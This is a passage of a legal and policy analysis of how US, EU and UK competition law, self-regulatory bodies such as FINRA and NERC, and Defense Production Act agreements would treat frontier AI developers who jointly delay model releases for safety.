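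### The 2000 guidelines

The Federal Trade Commission and U.S. Department of Justice's *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000) set out two "safety zones" in which the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration. Companies could use this general guidance without asking the agencies about a particular plan, filing anything or waiting for a reply.

The general zone covered a collaboration if its members and the venture itself together had no more than 20 percent of each market it might affect. If two companies had 6 percent each and their joint venture had 3 percent, their total of 15 percent was within the limit. Adding a third company with 6 percent would raise the total to 21 percent and put them all outside the zone. A separate zone for research applied if at least three independent rivals had the means and the incentive to do closely competing research.

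Three leading AI developers would probably have exceeded 20 percent of any market that a court was likely to define. They might have qualified for the research zone, but only if they could show that three more developers were close enough to the frontier. ICLE, a law and economics research centre that wants the agencies to restore the 20 percent zone, acknowledges that the guidelines gave no immunity, even for collaborations that qualified. The guidelines described how two agencies meant to use their discretion, and private plaintiffs could sue whatever a company's market share.

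Neither zone covered agreements that were illegal per se, and one of the guidelines' examples of such an agreement comes close to a coordinated delay. Two of the only three carburettor makers agree that one will design carburettors for cars of even-numbered model years and the other for odd-numbered years, which saves each of them money on design and tooling. The agencies considered this illegal per se because the "mere coordination of decisions on output is not integration", meaning that the companies had agreed on what not to make without combining any of their work.

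Under the guidelines, the agencies would apply the more favourable rule of reason to a restraint that companies reasonably needed for a real joint project. The three developers might have argued that their delay was part of a programme to test the models and help software makers repair the flaws. But the agencies, like the Supreme Court in the engineers' case, rejected any benefit "premised on the notion that competition itself is unreasonable". The guidelines did not cover possible harm to competition from standard-setting. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024.

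### Sharing information about cyberattacks

Companies under cyberattack can help one another by sharing what they know, such as how an intruder got in and which defences worked, but in the early 2010s many were reluctant to do so. According to the law firm Hunton, the Obama administration proposed legislation in 2011 that would have encouraged sharing. By 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC had found that some companies hesitated to share threat information because lawyers had warned them about antitrust law, especially where competitors were involved.

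On April 10, 2014, the DOJ and FTC issued a joint statement saying that antitrust law did not, and should not, block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. According to Mondaq's *DOJ and FTC Issue Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information*, they reasoned that threat data is highly technical and very different from information about future prices or output, and that sharing it cuts costs, which benefits customers. Companies still needed safeguards to keep commercially sensitive information out of the exchange. Bill Baer, who ran the DOJ's Antitrust Division, called the legality of properly designed sharing an "antitrust no-brainer", according to National Law Review's *DOJ and FTC Opine on Information Sharing* (2014).

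Even if the legal question was easy, Congress had a reason to act, because the agencies could speak only for themselves. As Just Security explains, their statement did not protect companies from private plaintiffs or from claims under state law. A company lawyer who fully accepted the statement still had to consider the cost of defending even a weak suit for treble damages. The agencies could also change their policy, as they later did with the 2000 guidelines.

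Some of the companies' worries had nothing to do with competition. Braverman (2014), in *FTC, DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement Encouraging Private Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, warned that the statement did not reduce liability under privacy laws, which a company might break by sharing customer data. Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014) added that companies supported legislation in large part because it might include a safe harbour. The companies had an interest in presenting the law as an obstacle, since a statute could give them protection that a policy statement could not.

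Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015, 20 months after the agencies' statement. Under the Act, private companies could share certain information or help one another for cybersecurity purposes without this being "considered a violation of any provision of antitrust laws". This went further than the laws of 1984 and 2004, which still require a registered joint venture to defend itself under the rule of reason and pay for the harm it causes.

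An article in Just Security argues that the Act may not have greatly changed what companies could lawfully share, but made them much more certain of what was lawful. That is plausible, because the agencies already considered most of this sharing lawful. However, the article is not a neutral source. Its writers had drafted a legislative proposal on AI through the Law Reform Institute, which also advised the sponsors of a 2026 bill modelled on the 2015 Act. The article also gives no figures on how much more companies shared after 2015, so the Act's effect on behaviour is less certain than its effect on the law.

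The three AI developers would need more legal protection than the cybersecurity companies did. Congress protected an exchange of technical information that the agencies already regarded as harmless, and the companies that took part kept competing for customers. A three-month delay would suspend some of that competition, and the agencies' guidelines treated a bare agreement on output as illegal per se, so a statute protecting the delay would have to change what the law allows.

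## Private rule-makers under public approval in securities, electricity and emergencies

Congress has sometimes let rival companies make rules or plans together if a public body approves them. It has allowed this for securities dealers since 1938 and for electricity companies since 2005, and the Defense Production Act allows it for national defence. In all three systems, people who know the industry answer most of the technical questions and a public authority judges the effect on competition.

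### Brokers' rules and the SEC

In the 1930s dealers traded many shares directly with one another rather than on a stock exchange, and Congress wanted them to help police this trade. A 1938 law let them form associations to write rules and discipline members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) became the main association. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). A firm that trades securities with the public generally has to belong to FINRA.

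An association needs the SEC's permission to take on this role. The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* requires the SEC to publish the application and invite comments. Within 90 days, or longer if the applicant agrees, the SEC must register the association or open proceedings on whether to refuse. The association must also submit later rule changes to the SEC, which normally publishes them for comment before deciding whether they are consistent with the securities laws. The SEC can also amend the rules itself and hear appeals from members that FINRA punishes.

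The U.S. Code's *Registered securities associations* bars an association's rules from imposing any burden on competition "not necessary or appropriate" to the purposes of the securities laws. A rule that reduces competition can therefore be lawful if it serves one of those purposes, such as protecting investors.

This test is more generous than the rule of reason. For example, an exam for new brokers keeps some people out of the business. In an ordinary antitrust case, FINRA would have to show that the exam benefits competition, which the engineers failed to do in their 1978 case. For the SEC, it is enough that the exam protects investors and that the burden is appropriate to that end. Congress decided that investor protection counts and gave a specialist agency the job of weighing it.

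### When courts infer immunity

The securities laws contain no general antitrust exemption. In an antitrust suit over conduct the SEC oversees, a court may have to decide whether Congress meant securities law to replace antitrust law. If so, the defendants have implied immunity. The Supreme Court developed the test in three cases.

Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, did not belong to the New York Stock Exchange but had private telephone lines to firms that did. The exchange ordered its members to cut the lines and would not tell him why. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that judges should infer antitrust immunity only where, and only as far as, it is necessary to make the securities laws work. The SEC had no power to review how the exchange applied its rules to a particular dealer, so an antitrust court was the only check on how it did so. The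 exchange lost because it had given Silver no notice or hearing.

In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), an investor challenged the fixed commissions that the exchange's members charged. This was price fixing, but the SEC had direct power over the commissions and had reviewed them for years. The Supreme Court held that the members were immune from antitrust liability, since an antitrust court might otherwise forbid a rate that the SEC had allowed. By the time of the ruling, the SEC had abolished fixed commissions.

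*Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007) concerned ten investment banks that sold shares in newly listed companies. Investors accused them of making buyers pay inflated commissions or promise to buy more shares later at higher prices. The Court considered four things:

1. whether the SEC had the power to supervise the conduct;
2. whether it had used that power;
3. whether applying both securities and antitrust law might subject the banks to conflicting requirements;
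4. whether the conduct lay squarely within the area that securities law seeks to regulate.

The banks won on all four points, even though the Court assumed that the SEC disapproved of what they had done. Lawful dealings with buyers were hard to distinguish from unlawful ones, and the Court feared that different juries would distinguish them differently. The investors therefore lost their claim to treble damages and had to rely on the securities laws.

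AI developers would fail at the first question. If no regulator has power over when they release models, antitrust law has no regulation to conflict with. A private standards body that copied FINRA's committees and disciplinary rules, as the head of Google DeepMind proposed in July 2026, would not gain implied immunity by doing so. Its members could be sued under antitrust law, as the exchange was after it cut off Silver's telephones.

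### The missing odd eighths

In the 1990s the NASD owned NASDAQ, an electronic stock market that depended on competing dealers called market makers. Each market maker quoted a price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it, and earned the difference, called the spread. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. Competition between dealers should have kept spreads on popular shares narrow.

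*Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, a 1994 paper by the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz, compared 100 of the most actively traded NASDAQ shares of 1991 with 100 shares of similar price and company size on the New York and American exchanges. Quotes ending in an odd eighth (1/8, 3/8, 5/8 or 7/8) should appear regularly if dealers set prices independently, and on the exchanges they did. They were almost entirely missing for 70 of the 100 NASDAQ shares, including Apple. Trading volume and the other usual explanations for wide spreads could not account for this, so Christie and Schultz raised the possibility that the dealers were tacitly colluding.

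Newspapers reported the study in late May 1994. Within a day or so, dealers in several leading shares, including Microsoft, began to use odd eighths, and spreads on those shares fell by nearly half. Such a sudden change is hard to explain by the economics of trading those shares.

The Justice Department sued 24 market makers in 1996. According to the Federal Register's summary, the complaint described a convention that a dealer whose own spread was 75 cents or more should quote only in even eighths of a dollar. Under that convention, the gap between the market's best buying and selling prices could not fall below 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again at a 25-cent gap would lose $250 to the spread, compared with $125 at a gap of one eighth.

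The SEC investigated the NASD as well as the dealers. According to the appendix to the SEC's findings, traders testified that the convention was a tradition and the "professional" way to trade, and several had learned it from senior colleagues. According to the main report, the NASD had been aware of the convention since 1990, four years before the study, and market makers had undue influence over its disciplinary process. The SEC found that the NASD had for some time failed to make a proper inquiry and had been lax about rules that obliged dealers to honour their quotes and report their trades. In August 1996 the SEC (1996) censured the NASD, which accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

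Later that month the SEC adopted new order handling rules, which the Federal Register (1998) describes as designed to promote competition and better pricing. The rules required dealers to display customers' orders that improved on the dealers' own quotes. An investor willing to accept a price ending in an odd eighth could now compete with the dealers directly.

The SEC had the power to approve the NASD's written rules, but the quoting convention was a custom that nobody had submitted for approval. AI developers could develop a similar custom, such as an expectation that nobody releases a model within a month of a joint test. It would be harder to detect because frontier developers release only a few major models a year, whereas Christie and Schultz had a year of quotes on 100 stocks and another market to compare them with. An authority would have to rely more on records of what the developers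 told one another.

Critics still accuse FINRA of being too gentle with its members. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026) cites a former head of enforcement who said that some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay FINRA's fines than to comply. The consultancy SLCG thought at least 13 high-risk firms qualified for FINRA's "restricted" label in the first year it was available, but FINRA applied it to none. That is striking, even though SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases and so has some interest in finding fault.

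### Electricity reliability standards

Electricity companies in a region share one physical network, and a fault at one company can black out its neighbours. For decades the companies followed voluntary standards from an industry body, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). After a blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, Congress made reliability standards compulsory in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act (Title 16 of the U.S. Code).

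Section 215 allows the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to certify one organisation to write and enforce the standards, and the commission chose NERC. The organisation must be independent of the companies it regulates, but those companies must have a fair say in choosing its directors. Its committees must balance the different interests, and the public must have a chance to comment. The system then works as follows:

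1. NERC drafts a standard and files it with the commission.
2. The commission approves it if it is reasonable, does not unduly favour anyone, and is in the public interest. It then binds every user, owner and operator of the main grid.
3. If the commission disapproves of any part, it sends the standard back. It can also order NERC to submit a standard on a particular problem.
4. NERC can penalise a company that breaks an approved standard, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The penalty takes effect on the 31st day after NERC reports it to the commission, at the earliest, and the commission can review it.

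When the commission decides whether to approve a standard, it must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but it "shall not defer with respect to the effect of a standard on competition". Suppose NERC proposes that every power plant install a device that keeps it running through a sudden drop in voltage. The commission should take seriously the view of NERC's engineers, who know how large a drop plants should be able to withstand. But if the device would cost a small wind farm far more per unit of electricity than a large gas plant, the commission has to decide for itself whether the standard would unfairly drive small producers out of the market.

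Although the commission is an energy regulator rather than an antitrust agency, it has enough experience of electricity markets to judge competition in them without referring the question to the Justice Department. Section 215 contains no antitrust exemption, but companies need one less because approved standards are binding. Members of NERC's committees still have to be careful about what they discuss while drafting standards.

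The boundary between technical and other judgements has caused trouble. According to Moot's *When Should the FERC Defer to the NERC?*, the commission issued nine orders in March 2010 that showed deep dissatisfaction with how NERC was developing standards. The statute leaves open how far the commission can require specific changes and how much deference "due weight" means, and the orders raised both questions. If the commission dictates the wording, it takes over the engineers' job, but if it only sends drafts back, a weak standard or a gap can remain while the two bodies argue.

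Macey, Welton and Wiseman (2024) argue in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* that self-regulation of the grid was good enough when regulated monopolies ran nearly every part of the system. The monopolies' interests were close to the public's, and it was clear whom to hold accountable. The paper argues that competition has since weakened both conditions, and that climate change calls for expertise that NERC lacks. If this is right, frontier AI is a poor candidate for the same approach, because its leading companies have been rivals from the start.

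### Voluntary agreements for national defence

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the government bring competitors together to plan how they will meet a national need (U.S. Code, *Title 50—War and National Defense*). The definition of national defence now extends to emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, according to *Defense Production Act*, a June 2025 review by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

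An agreement under section 708 goes through these steps:

1. The president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence, and usually delegates the rest to a sponsoring agency.
2. The agency consults the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before it approaches any companies. It also needs the Attorney General's approval to approach them.
3. The agency chairs meetings to draft the agreement, with representatives of the Attorney General and the FTC present. It gives seven days' public notice and keeps a verbatim transcript. Outsiders may attend unless the subject is confidential.
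4. The agency certifies that the agreement is necessary.
5. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC, finds in writing that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the purpose.
6. The agreement takes effect for up to five years and can be renewed. The companies carry it out through detailed "plans of action", each of which needs its own certification and finding.

The sponsoring agency decides whether the country needs the agreement, and the Attorney General decides whether it restricts competition more than necessary. Either can change or end it at any time after consulting the other and the FTC. The participating companies must be reasonably representative of their industry, which makes it harder for two or three leading companies to draw up a plan that suits only them.

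In return, the companies get a defence against civil and criminal antitrust cases under both federal and state law. A company that relies on it must prove that it followed the rules, that its conduct was within the scope of the agreement, and that the government authorised and actively supervised the arrangement. The defence fails if the other side shows that the company acted in order to violate the antitrust laws. Companies can still be sued, but the defence protects them much more than a business review letter would.

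Another provision gives a company a defence if it breaks a customer's contract mainly because of something it did under the agreement during an emergency, although it must still limit the customer's losses as far as possible. The joint venture and cybersecurity laws offer no comparable defence to a supplier that has promised delivery by a certain date.

### The pandemic agreement, 2020 to 2025

In spring 2020, American hospitals were short of masks, gowns and ventilators. To plan together where to send supplies, manufacturers and distributors would have had to tell competitors about their stocks, customers and capacity. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) began work on a section 708 agreement in April.

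FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) records the agreement's early stages. On May 12, FEMA announced a public meeting, which it held on May 21. It took comments until June 5 and received 34. FEMA published the agreement on August 17 with notice of the Attorney General's finding.

FEMA retained the final decision on what companies did under the agreement, and only companies it invited could join. In general, they would send sensitive information to FEMA rather than to one another, and FEMA would combine and anonymise it before passing it on. Where direct exchange was necessary, FEMA would supervise it closely. A company that left was to set aside and delete what it had learned, apart from records it had to keep. Justice Department and FTC officials could attend meetings, inspect proposed actions and warn the committee if something went beyond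 the legal protection.

On October 13, FEMA held the first meeting to put the agreement into practice, a two-hour online session. The first hour was open to the public and the second only to companies that had signed (FEMA, 2020). The first plan of action, on protective equipment, followed in December, almost seven months after FEMA had announced the May meeting. FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement with Private Industry to Respond to Pandemics* (2021) explains that companies could now discuss production capacity and even "pricing considerations" more freely than antitrust law usually allows.

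FEMA added four more plans in May 2021 and one on healthcare supply chains in February 2022. By May 2022 it was cancelling a series of meetings under the supply-chain plan, as FEMA's *Meetings To Implement Pandemic Response Voluntary Agreement* (2022) shows. The agreement's original five-year term ended on August 17, 2025.

FEMA officials and industry representatives told GAO that the agreement came too late to have a meaningful effect and duplicated other work. The officials blamed part of the delay on the Act's waiting periods, and in November 2024 FEMA asked Congress to relax them in emergencies. That would probably help only a little, because the ten days before contacting companies and the seven days before each meeting do not add up to seven months. Most of the time went on consulting, drafting and getting approvals, which would still be necessary with shorter waiting periods.

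Officials gave GAO a more favourable account of two agreements between the Transportation Department and shipping companies. The agreements date from the 1980s and 1990s and would give the military access to cargo ships and refuelling vessels in a war. The department has renewed them every five years, and officials said they were useful because they regularly brought the companies and the military together to plan. Section 708 seems to work better when the agreement is ready before the emergency. AI developers and a sponsoring agency could likewise agree on the terms of a delay before any model was dangerous enough to need one.

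The government still uses the law. In April 2026 the Justice Department cleared three plans of action for a consortium of nuclear fuel companies, covering subjects from uranium enrichment to finance. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) repeats the statutory finding that nothing less anticompetitive would work, but does not describe any alternatives the department considered, so outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly it looked for them. In June the president ordered similar agreements to increase munitions supplies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026).

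### What frontier AI would still need

FINRA and NERC can make their rules binding because a federal agency with statutory power backs each of them. Brokers cannot trade with the public outside the SEC's rules, and a power company cannot opt out of an approved reliability standard. Kahn writes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority over self-regulatory organisations, but section 215 gives the energy commission very similar powers over NERC. No federal agency has such powers over frontier AI developers.

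Without them, an AI body would depend on the companies for its evidence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July 2026, points out that outside evaluators get access to models at each company's discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. A developer that expected a bad result could decline the test. The NASD had far better access to its members' quotes and still did not act on what it knew, so an AI body would also need a regulator willing to check its work.

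The council's article raises a second problem, which a statute alone would not solve. There is no settled science of testing frontier models, and a model can change after it passes. NERC's engineers can work out which equipment failed in a blackout, and the energy commission can check their proposal against that evidence. An AI regulator would often have to give "due weight" to experts who disagree about what a test result means.

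The test results themselves could also be dangerous. The article notes that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was a national security asset, but that tests of frontier models soon would. Section 708 is better suited to this than the securities system because the sponsor can close meetings and withhold records on secret matters. But the verbatim transcripts would still exist, and whoever stored them would be an obvious target for spies.

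Section 708 is the only one of these systems that could cover frontier developers without new legislation. It is also permanent, because it is exempt from the Defense Production Act's expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Using it would still require a sponsoring agency that understood the models well enough to supervise the companies day by day. The most obvious source of that expertise, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lost its director in July 2026 after about three months, according to Kahn.

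The pandemic, nuclear fuel and munitions agreements were meant to increase supply, whereas delaying an AI model would reduce it. Until 2009 the statute tied these agreements to preparedness programmes and "the expansion of productive capacity and supply". Congress then deleted those words and left the broader purpose of helping to provide for national defence, although the section's heading still mentions expanding production. The present wording could therefore cover an agreement to hold back a dangerous model. The Attorney General would first have to find that nothing milder would work, and each developer would have to prove in court that an agency had actively supervised the delay.

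## European and British rules, 2003 to 2026

European competition law allows the three AI developers to make an agreement that restricts competition if they can prove that it brings enough other benefits to the people who use the product, an argument that American courts refuse to consider. Since 2004, however, companies have had to judge for themselves whether they qualify, and they risk heavy fines if they are wrong.

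### Article 101

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies, decisions by their associations and looser forms of coordination if their "object or effect" is to restrict competition and they may affect trade between member states. One of the treaty's examples is an agreement to limit or control production or technical development, which closely describes a coordinated delay. If an agreement is harmful by its nature, which lawyers call a restriction by object, the European Commission does not have to prove that it affected the market. A restriction by object resembles a per se offence in the United States, except that the companies may still try to justify it.

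To do so, they must prove all four conditions of Article 101(3):

1. The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction in the agreement is indispensable to the benefit.
4. The companies cannot eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

Hua and Belfield (2021), in a law review article also called *AI & Antitrust*, explain that the ban applies to any foreign company with customers in the EU, including American developers, and that fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover. Injured customers can also sue for their loss plus interest, but not for treble damages. Such claims can still be very large. Hua and Belfield mention a British claim against Mastercard for £14 billion on behalf of 46 million consumers, which later settled for £200 million.

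Until 2004, companies notified their agreements to the Commission, which alone could grant an exemption. In 1999 it allowed the main European makers of washing machines to stop making and importing their least energy-efficient models. The Commission estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the more efficient machines. This is probably the closest European precedent for AI developers who want to hold back a dangerous product, since the manufacturers agreed not to sell certain models and won approval partly because of benefits to the wider public.

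But the Commission received far more notifications than it could decide. Regulation 1/2003, which took effect in May 2004, abolished the notification system. Companies now assess their own agreements, and the Commission, national competition authorities and national courts can all apply the four conditions.

### Asking the Commission for reassurance

The Commission can still declare that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement if the EU's public interest requires it. National courts could not contradict such a decision, so it would protect the developers much better than a business review letter from the US Justice Department. But companies cannot apply for one, and the Commission had never issued one by the time it reviewed the regulation in 2024.

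Companies can instead ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter, which does not bind courts. The Commission relaxed its conditions for these letters in 2022, but it still answers only if the question is new or unresolved and a public answer would be useful. An agreement on AI safety would raise a new question. In July 2025 the Commission published two letters, one about port operators that wanted to buy electric equipment together and the other about carmakers that wanted to negotiate patent licences as a group.

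The Commission moved faster during the pandemic. In April 2020 it sent a comfort letter to Medicines for Europe, an association of generic drug makers, giving written assurance that it saw no infringement in their plan to coordinate production and stocks of intensive care medicines. The companies had to let any willing manufacturer join, keep minutes of their meetings, exchange only the information they needed, and stop when the risk of shortages had passed. They could not discuss prices. AI developers could accept all these terms, but their request would be harder to grant because, unlike the drug makers, they would not be trying to increase supply.

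A separate regulation automatically exempts joint research agreements between competitors that together hold no more than 25 percent of the market. Like the American law on joint ventures, it generally does not cover agreements to limit output or sales.

### Standards and sustainability agreements

Under its 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, which cover agreements between competitors, the Commission normally has no objection to a standard if everyone in the market can help to write it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and outsiders can use the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A standard method of testing for the hacking capability could meet these conditions. The three developers would have to let others help write it, although the Commission sometimes accepts a smaller drafting group that keeps outsiders informed and consults them.

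The Commission gives more room to sustainability standards, which may bind the companies that sign up. They can even require members to phase out a product, such as a type of plastic. The Commission considers such a standard unlikely to harm competition if it meets six conditions:

- The procedure is transparent, and any interested competitor can take part.
- Companies that do not want to join have no duty to comply.
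- Members may set themselves stricter requirements.
- Members exchange only the sensitive information that the standard needs.
- Outsiders have effective access to the results and can join later.
- The standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or else the members have no more than 20 percent of any affected market.

Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, calls this the only "soft safe harbour" that the Commission has written for competitors' standards since 2004. That is slightly too strong, because the conditions for ordinary standards do a similar job, but AI safety has no safe harbour of its own. The Commission defines sustainability broadly enough to include human rights and resilient infrastructure, so a developer could argue that protecting hospitals and power grids from hackers counts as sustainability. That argument is a stretch,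 but developers do not need it. The four conditions of Article 101(3) apply to every kind of agreement, and much of the Commission's guidance on sustainability would help developers argue that they meet those conditions.

The Commission accepts that companies may need to act together when any company that acted alone would lose business to the others. This is the developers' main reason for wanting a joint delay. The Commission also accepts that companies may eliminate competition for a limited time if competition can develop normally afterwards. Its example is a temporary limit on production of a less sustainable product while the companies introduce a better one. A three-month delay with an end date and no limit on research looks quite similar.

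The requirement that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits is harder to meet. The Commission counts benefits to society only when the people who buy the product substantially overlap with the people who benefit, as when drivers pay more for cleaner fuel and breathe the cleaner air. Suppose the delay costs ten million subscribers €10 each and lowers the chance of a major cyberattack by ten percentage points. If the attack would cost Europeans €3 billion, the expected benefit is €300 million. If subscribers would have borne a quarter of the damage, their share of the benefit is €75 million, less than the €100 million they lost. If the attack would have caused €30 billion of damage, their share would be €750 million and the agreement would easily meet the requirement.

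A European court could therefore weigh the danger of a biological weapon more readily than an American court could, since AI subscribers would be among the victims. The developers would still need evidence for the probabilities, which would be much harder to produce than figures on how much electricity washing machines use.

### The carmakers and their AdBlue tanks

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs. Injecting AdBlue, a urea solution, into the exhaust can remove most of these gases. A car with a larger AdBlue tank can inject more of it, or go further before the driver has to refill the tank.

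From June 2009 to October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group (including Audi and Porsche) coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills, and exchanged their assumptions about average AdBlue consumption. The European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter to the companies from its competition department, says this conduct could limit technical development and customers' choice. Each carmaker knew that the others would not offer a better tank, so it had less reason to clean exhaust gases more thoroughly than the law required. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said the companies "possessed the technology" to go further, according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021).

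The Commission treated the agreement as a restriction by object. It therefore did not help the companies to argue that they had not carried it out, as Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* explains. This case was the first in which the Commission found that collusion to limit technical development amounted to a cartel, according to Ashurst's *The car emission cleaning cartel*. The Commission reduced the fines by a fifth because of this novelty.

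The fines still totalled €875,189,000. Volkswagen was fined €502 million and BMW about €373 million, according to La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules*. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. All three admitted their part and settled, according to *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021), a copy of the official announcement published by the trade body IAAF. This makes the case a firmer precedent than the American smog case, which ended without findings.

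In the letter, the competition department also listed eight kinds of cooperation that it saw no reason to investigate further, and gave its reasons. Several have fairly close counterparts among AI developers.

| What the carmakers did together | Why the department did not object | A possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Developed software for dosing AdBlue | Each company set it up separately for its own models | Shared testing software |
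| Concentrated joint research on one technology | Each could develop and sell alternatives | Joint research on one type of safeguard |
| Set minimum quality requirements for parts | Each could demand more | Minimum security requirements |
| Planned a supply network for AdBlue | They shared demand data only in anonymous, combined form | Combined statistics on incidents |
| Prepared a common position on future laws | They used it only to influence legislation | A joint proposal for a licensing law |

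The department's view does not bind the Commission itself or the courts. The Commission also looked at the companies' cooperation on particle filters for petrol cars but did not find enough evidence of an infringement, according to Reed Smith's *EC imposes 875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021).

AI developers could run into the same trouble if they agreed on a maximum level of safety. Suppose all three can build safeguards that block 99 percent of hacking requests, but they agree to stop at 95 percent because the better version is slow and annoys customers. That would be much like what the carmakers did. If they instead agreed on 95 percent as a minimum and competed to do better, the agreement would resemble the quality requirements the department accepted.

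### Private bodies that control a market

The EU's Court of Justice has sometimes allowed private rules that restrict competition without testing them against the four conditions. In *Wouters* (2002), Dutch lawyers challenged their bar association's ban on partnerships with accountants. The Court agreed that the ban restricted competition, but held that it did not break the treaty, because the bar could reasonably consider it necessary to keep lawyers independent and protect clients' secrets. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), the Court applied the same approach to anti-doping rules in sport and asked whether the penalties went further than necessary.

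In 1978, American engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding on safety grounds and lost. European judges are more willing to consider such a defence, but they require a real connection between the restriction and its purpose. In Italy, a committee made up mainly of hauliers' representatives set minimum prices for road haulage, which Italy defended by arguing that underpaid hauliers would neglect safety. In *API* (2014), the Court of Justice rejected this defence because Italy had referred to road safety only in general terms, and limits on speed and driving hours would protect the public more directly. The Court would also reject a delay that AI developers justified only by referring to catastrophe in general terms.

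The Court has been stricter with bodies that decide who may enter a market where they also have a commercial interest. Portugal's accountants' association required its members to take training courses, sold courses itself and decided which competing courses counted. In *OTOC* (2013), the Court objected that the association had kept part of the market for itself and judged its competitors on unequal terms.

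*European Superleague* (2023) concerned FIFA and UEFA, football's world and European governing bodies, which threatened to punish clubs and players that joined a breakaway league. Both organise their own competitions and claimed the power to approve new ones. The Court held that this power was itself a restriction by object and an abuse of their dominant position unless it was subject to transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory criteria, proportionate penalties and a proper procedure. The Court did not decide whether they had to approve the Super League.

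An AI standards body controlled by its largest members would be in much the same position as UEFA if developers needed its approval to sell models. It would need to publish its tests before a newcomer applied, give reasons for a refusal and let someone independent hear the appeal.

The Super League judgment also means that *Wouters* cannot be used to justify restrictions by object. If the Commission classified a three-month delay that way, the developers could rely only on Article 101(3) and would have to prove all four of its conditions. A standards body's rule that members must test their models before release would have a better chance under *Wouters*, because it leaves each company free to release as soon as it is ready.

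### Harmonised standards under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and leaves much of the detail to standards. Private organisations write these standards for the Commission:

1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies, to write them. It sent its request in May 2023.
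2. A joint committee, JTC 21, drafts them with experts whom the national bodies nominate, many of them from industry.
3. Consultants working for the Commission check whether the drafts cover the Act's requirements.
4. The national bodies consult the public and vote.
5. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

The text becomes a harmonised standard with legal effect only at that point. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers. A company may instead meet those requirements another way, whereas an American electricity company must follow an approved reliability standard.

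The system has been slow, and the drafters missed their original deadline of April 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC decided to let drafts skip a final vote if they did well in the earlier one, and aimed to have the main standards ready in the last quarter of 2026. In November the Commission proposed to postpone the duties on high-risk systems, largely because companies had no standards to follow. The EU Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval to changes in the AI rules in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Because the standards process takes more than three years, it could not settle the terms of a three-month delay.

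These standards also do not cover frontier models as such. Companies that make general-purpose models can instead follow a code of practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission in 2025 after consulting about a thousand participants. The code covers testing, outside evaluation and the reporting of serious incidents. Constantin (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Europe had already put much of what Anthropic's chief executive wanted into law in August 2025. That is fair on evaluation, but the Act gives competitors no permission to agree on a delay.

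The Commission could also use the AI Act to impose a delay itself. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models, and it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If it ordered all three developers to wait, they would not have to defend an agreement under Article 101, which does not apply when a public authority leaves companies no choice about their conduct. The Commission would have to establish the danger from each model, but it would not have to rely on the developers' choice of three months.

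### Britain

The UK's Competition Act 1998 contains a ban and four exemption conditions almost identical to those in Article 101, and British companies also assess their own agreements. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been more generous than the Commission about climate benefits. Under its Green Agreements Guidance of October 2023, companies may count the benefits of a climate change agreement to all UK consumers, whether or not they buy the product.

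In the earlier example, the delay failed because it cost subscribers €100 million and saved them only €75 million. Under the CMA's approach to climate change, the whole €300 million would count and the delay would pass. The CMA justified this approach by citing the exceptional scale of the threat and the UK's binding climate commitments. AI developers could make a similar argument about scale, but Britain has no comparable legal target for AI risk. The guidance is also limited to environmental agreements, so the CMA would have to extend it to cover AI safety.

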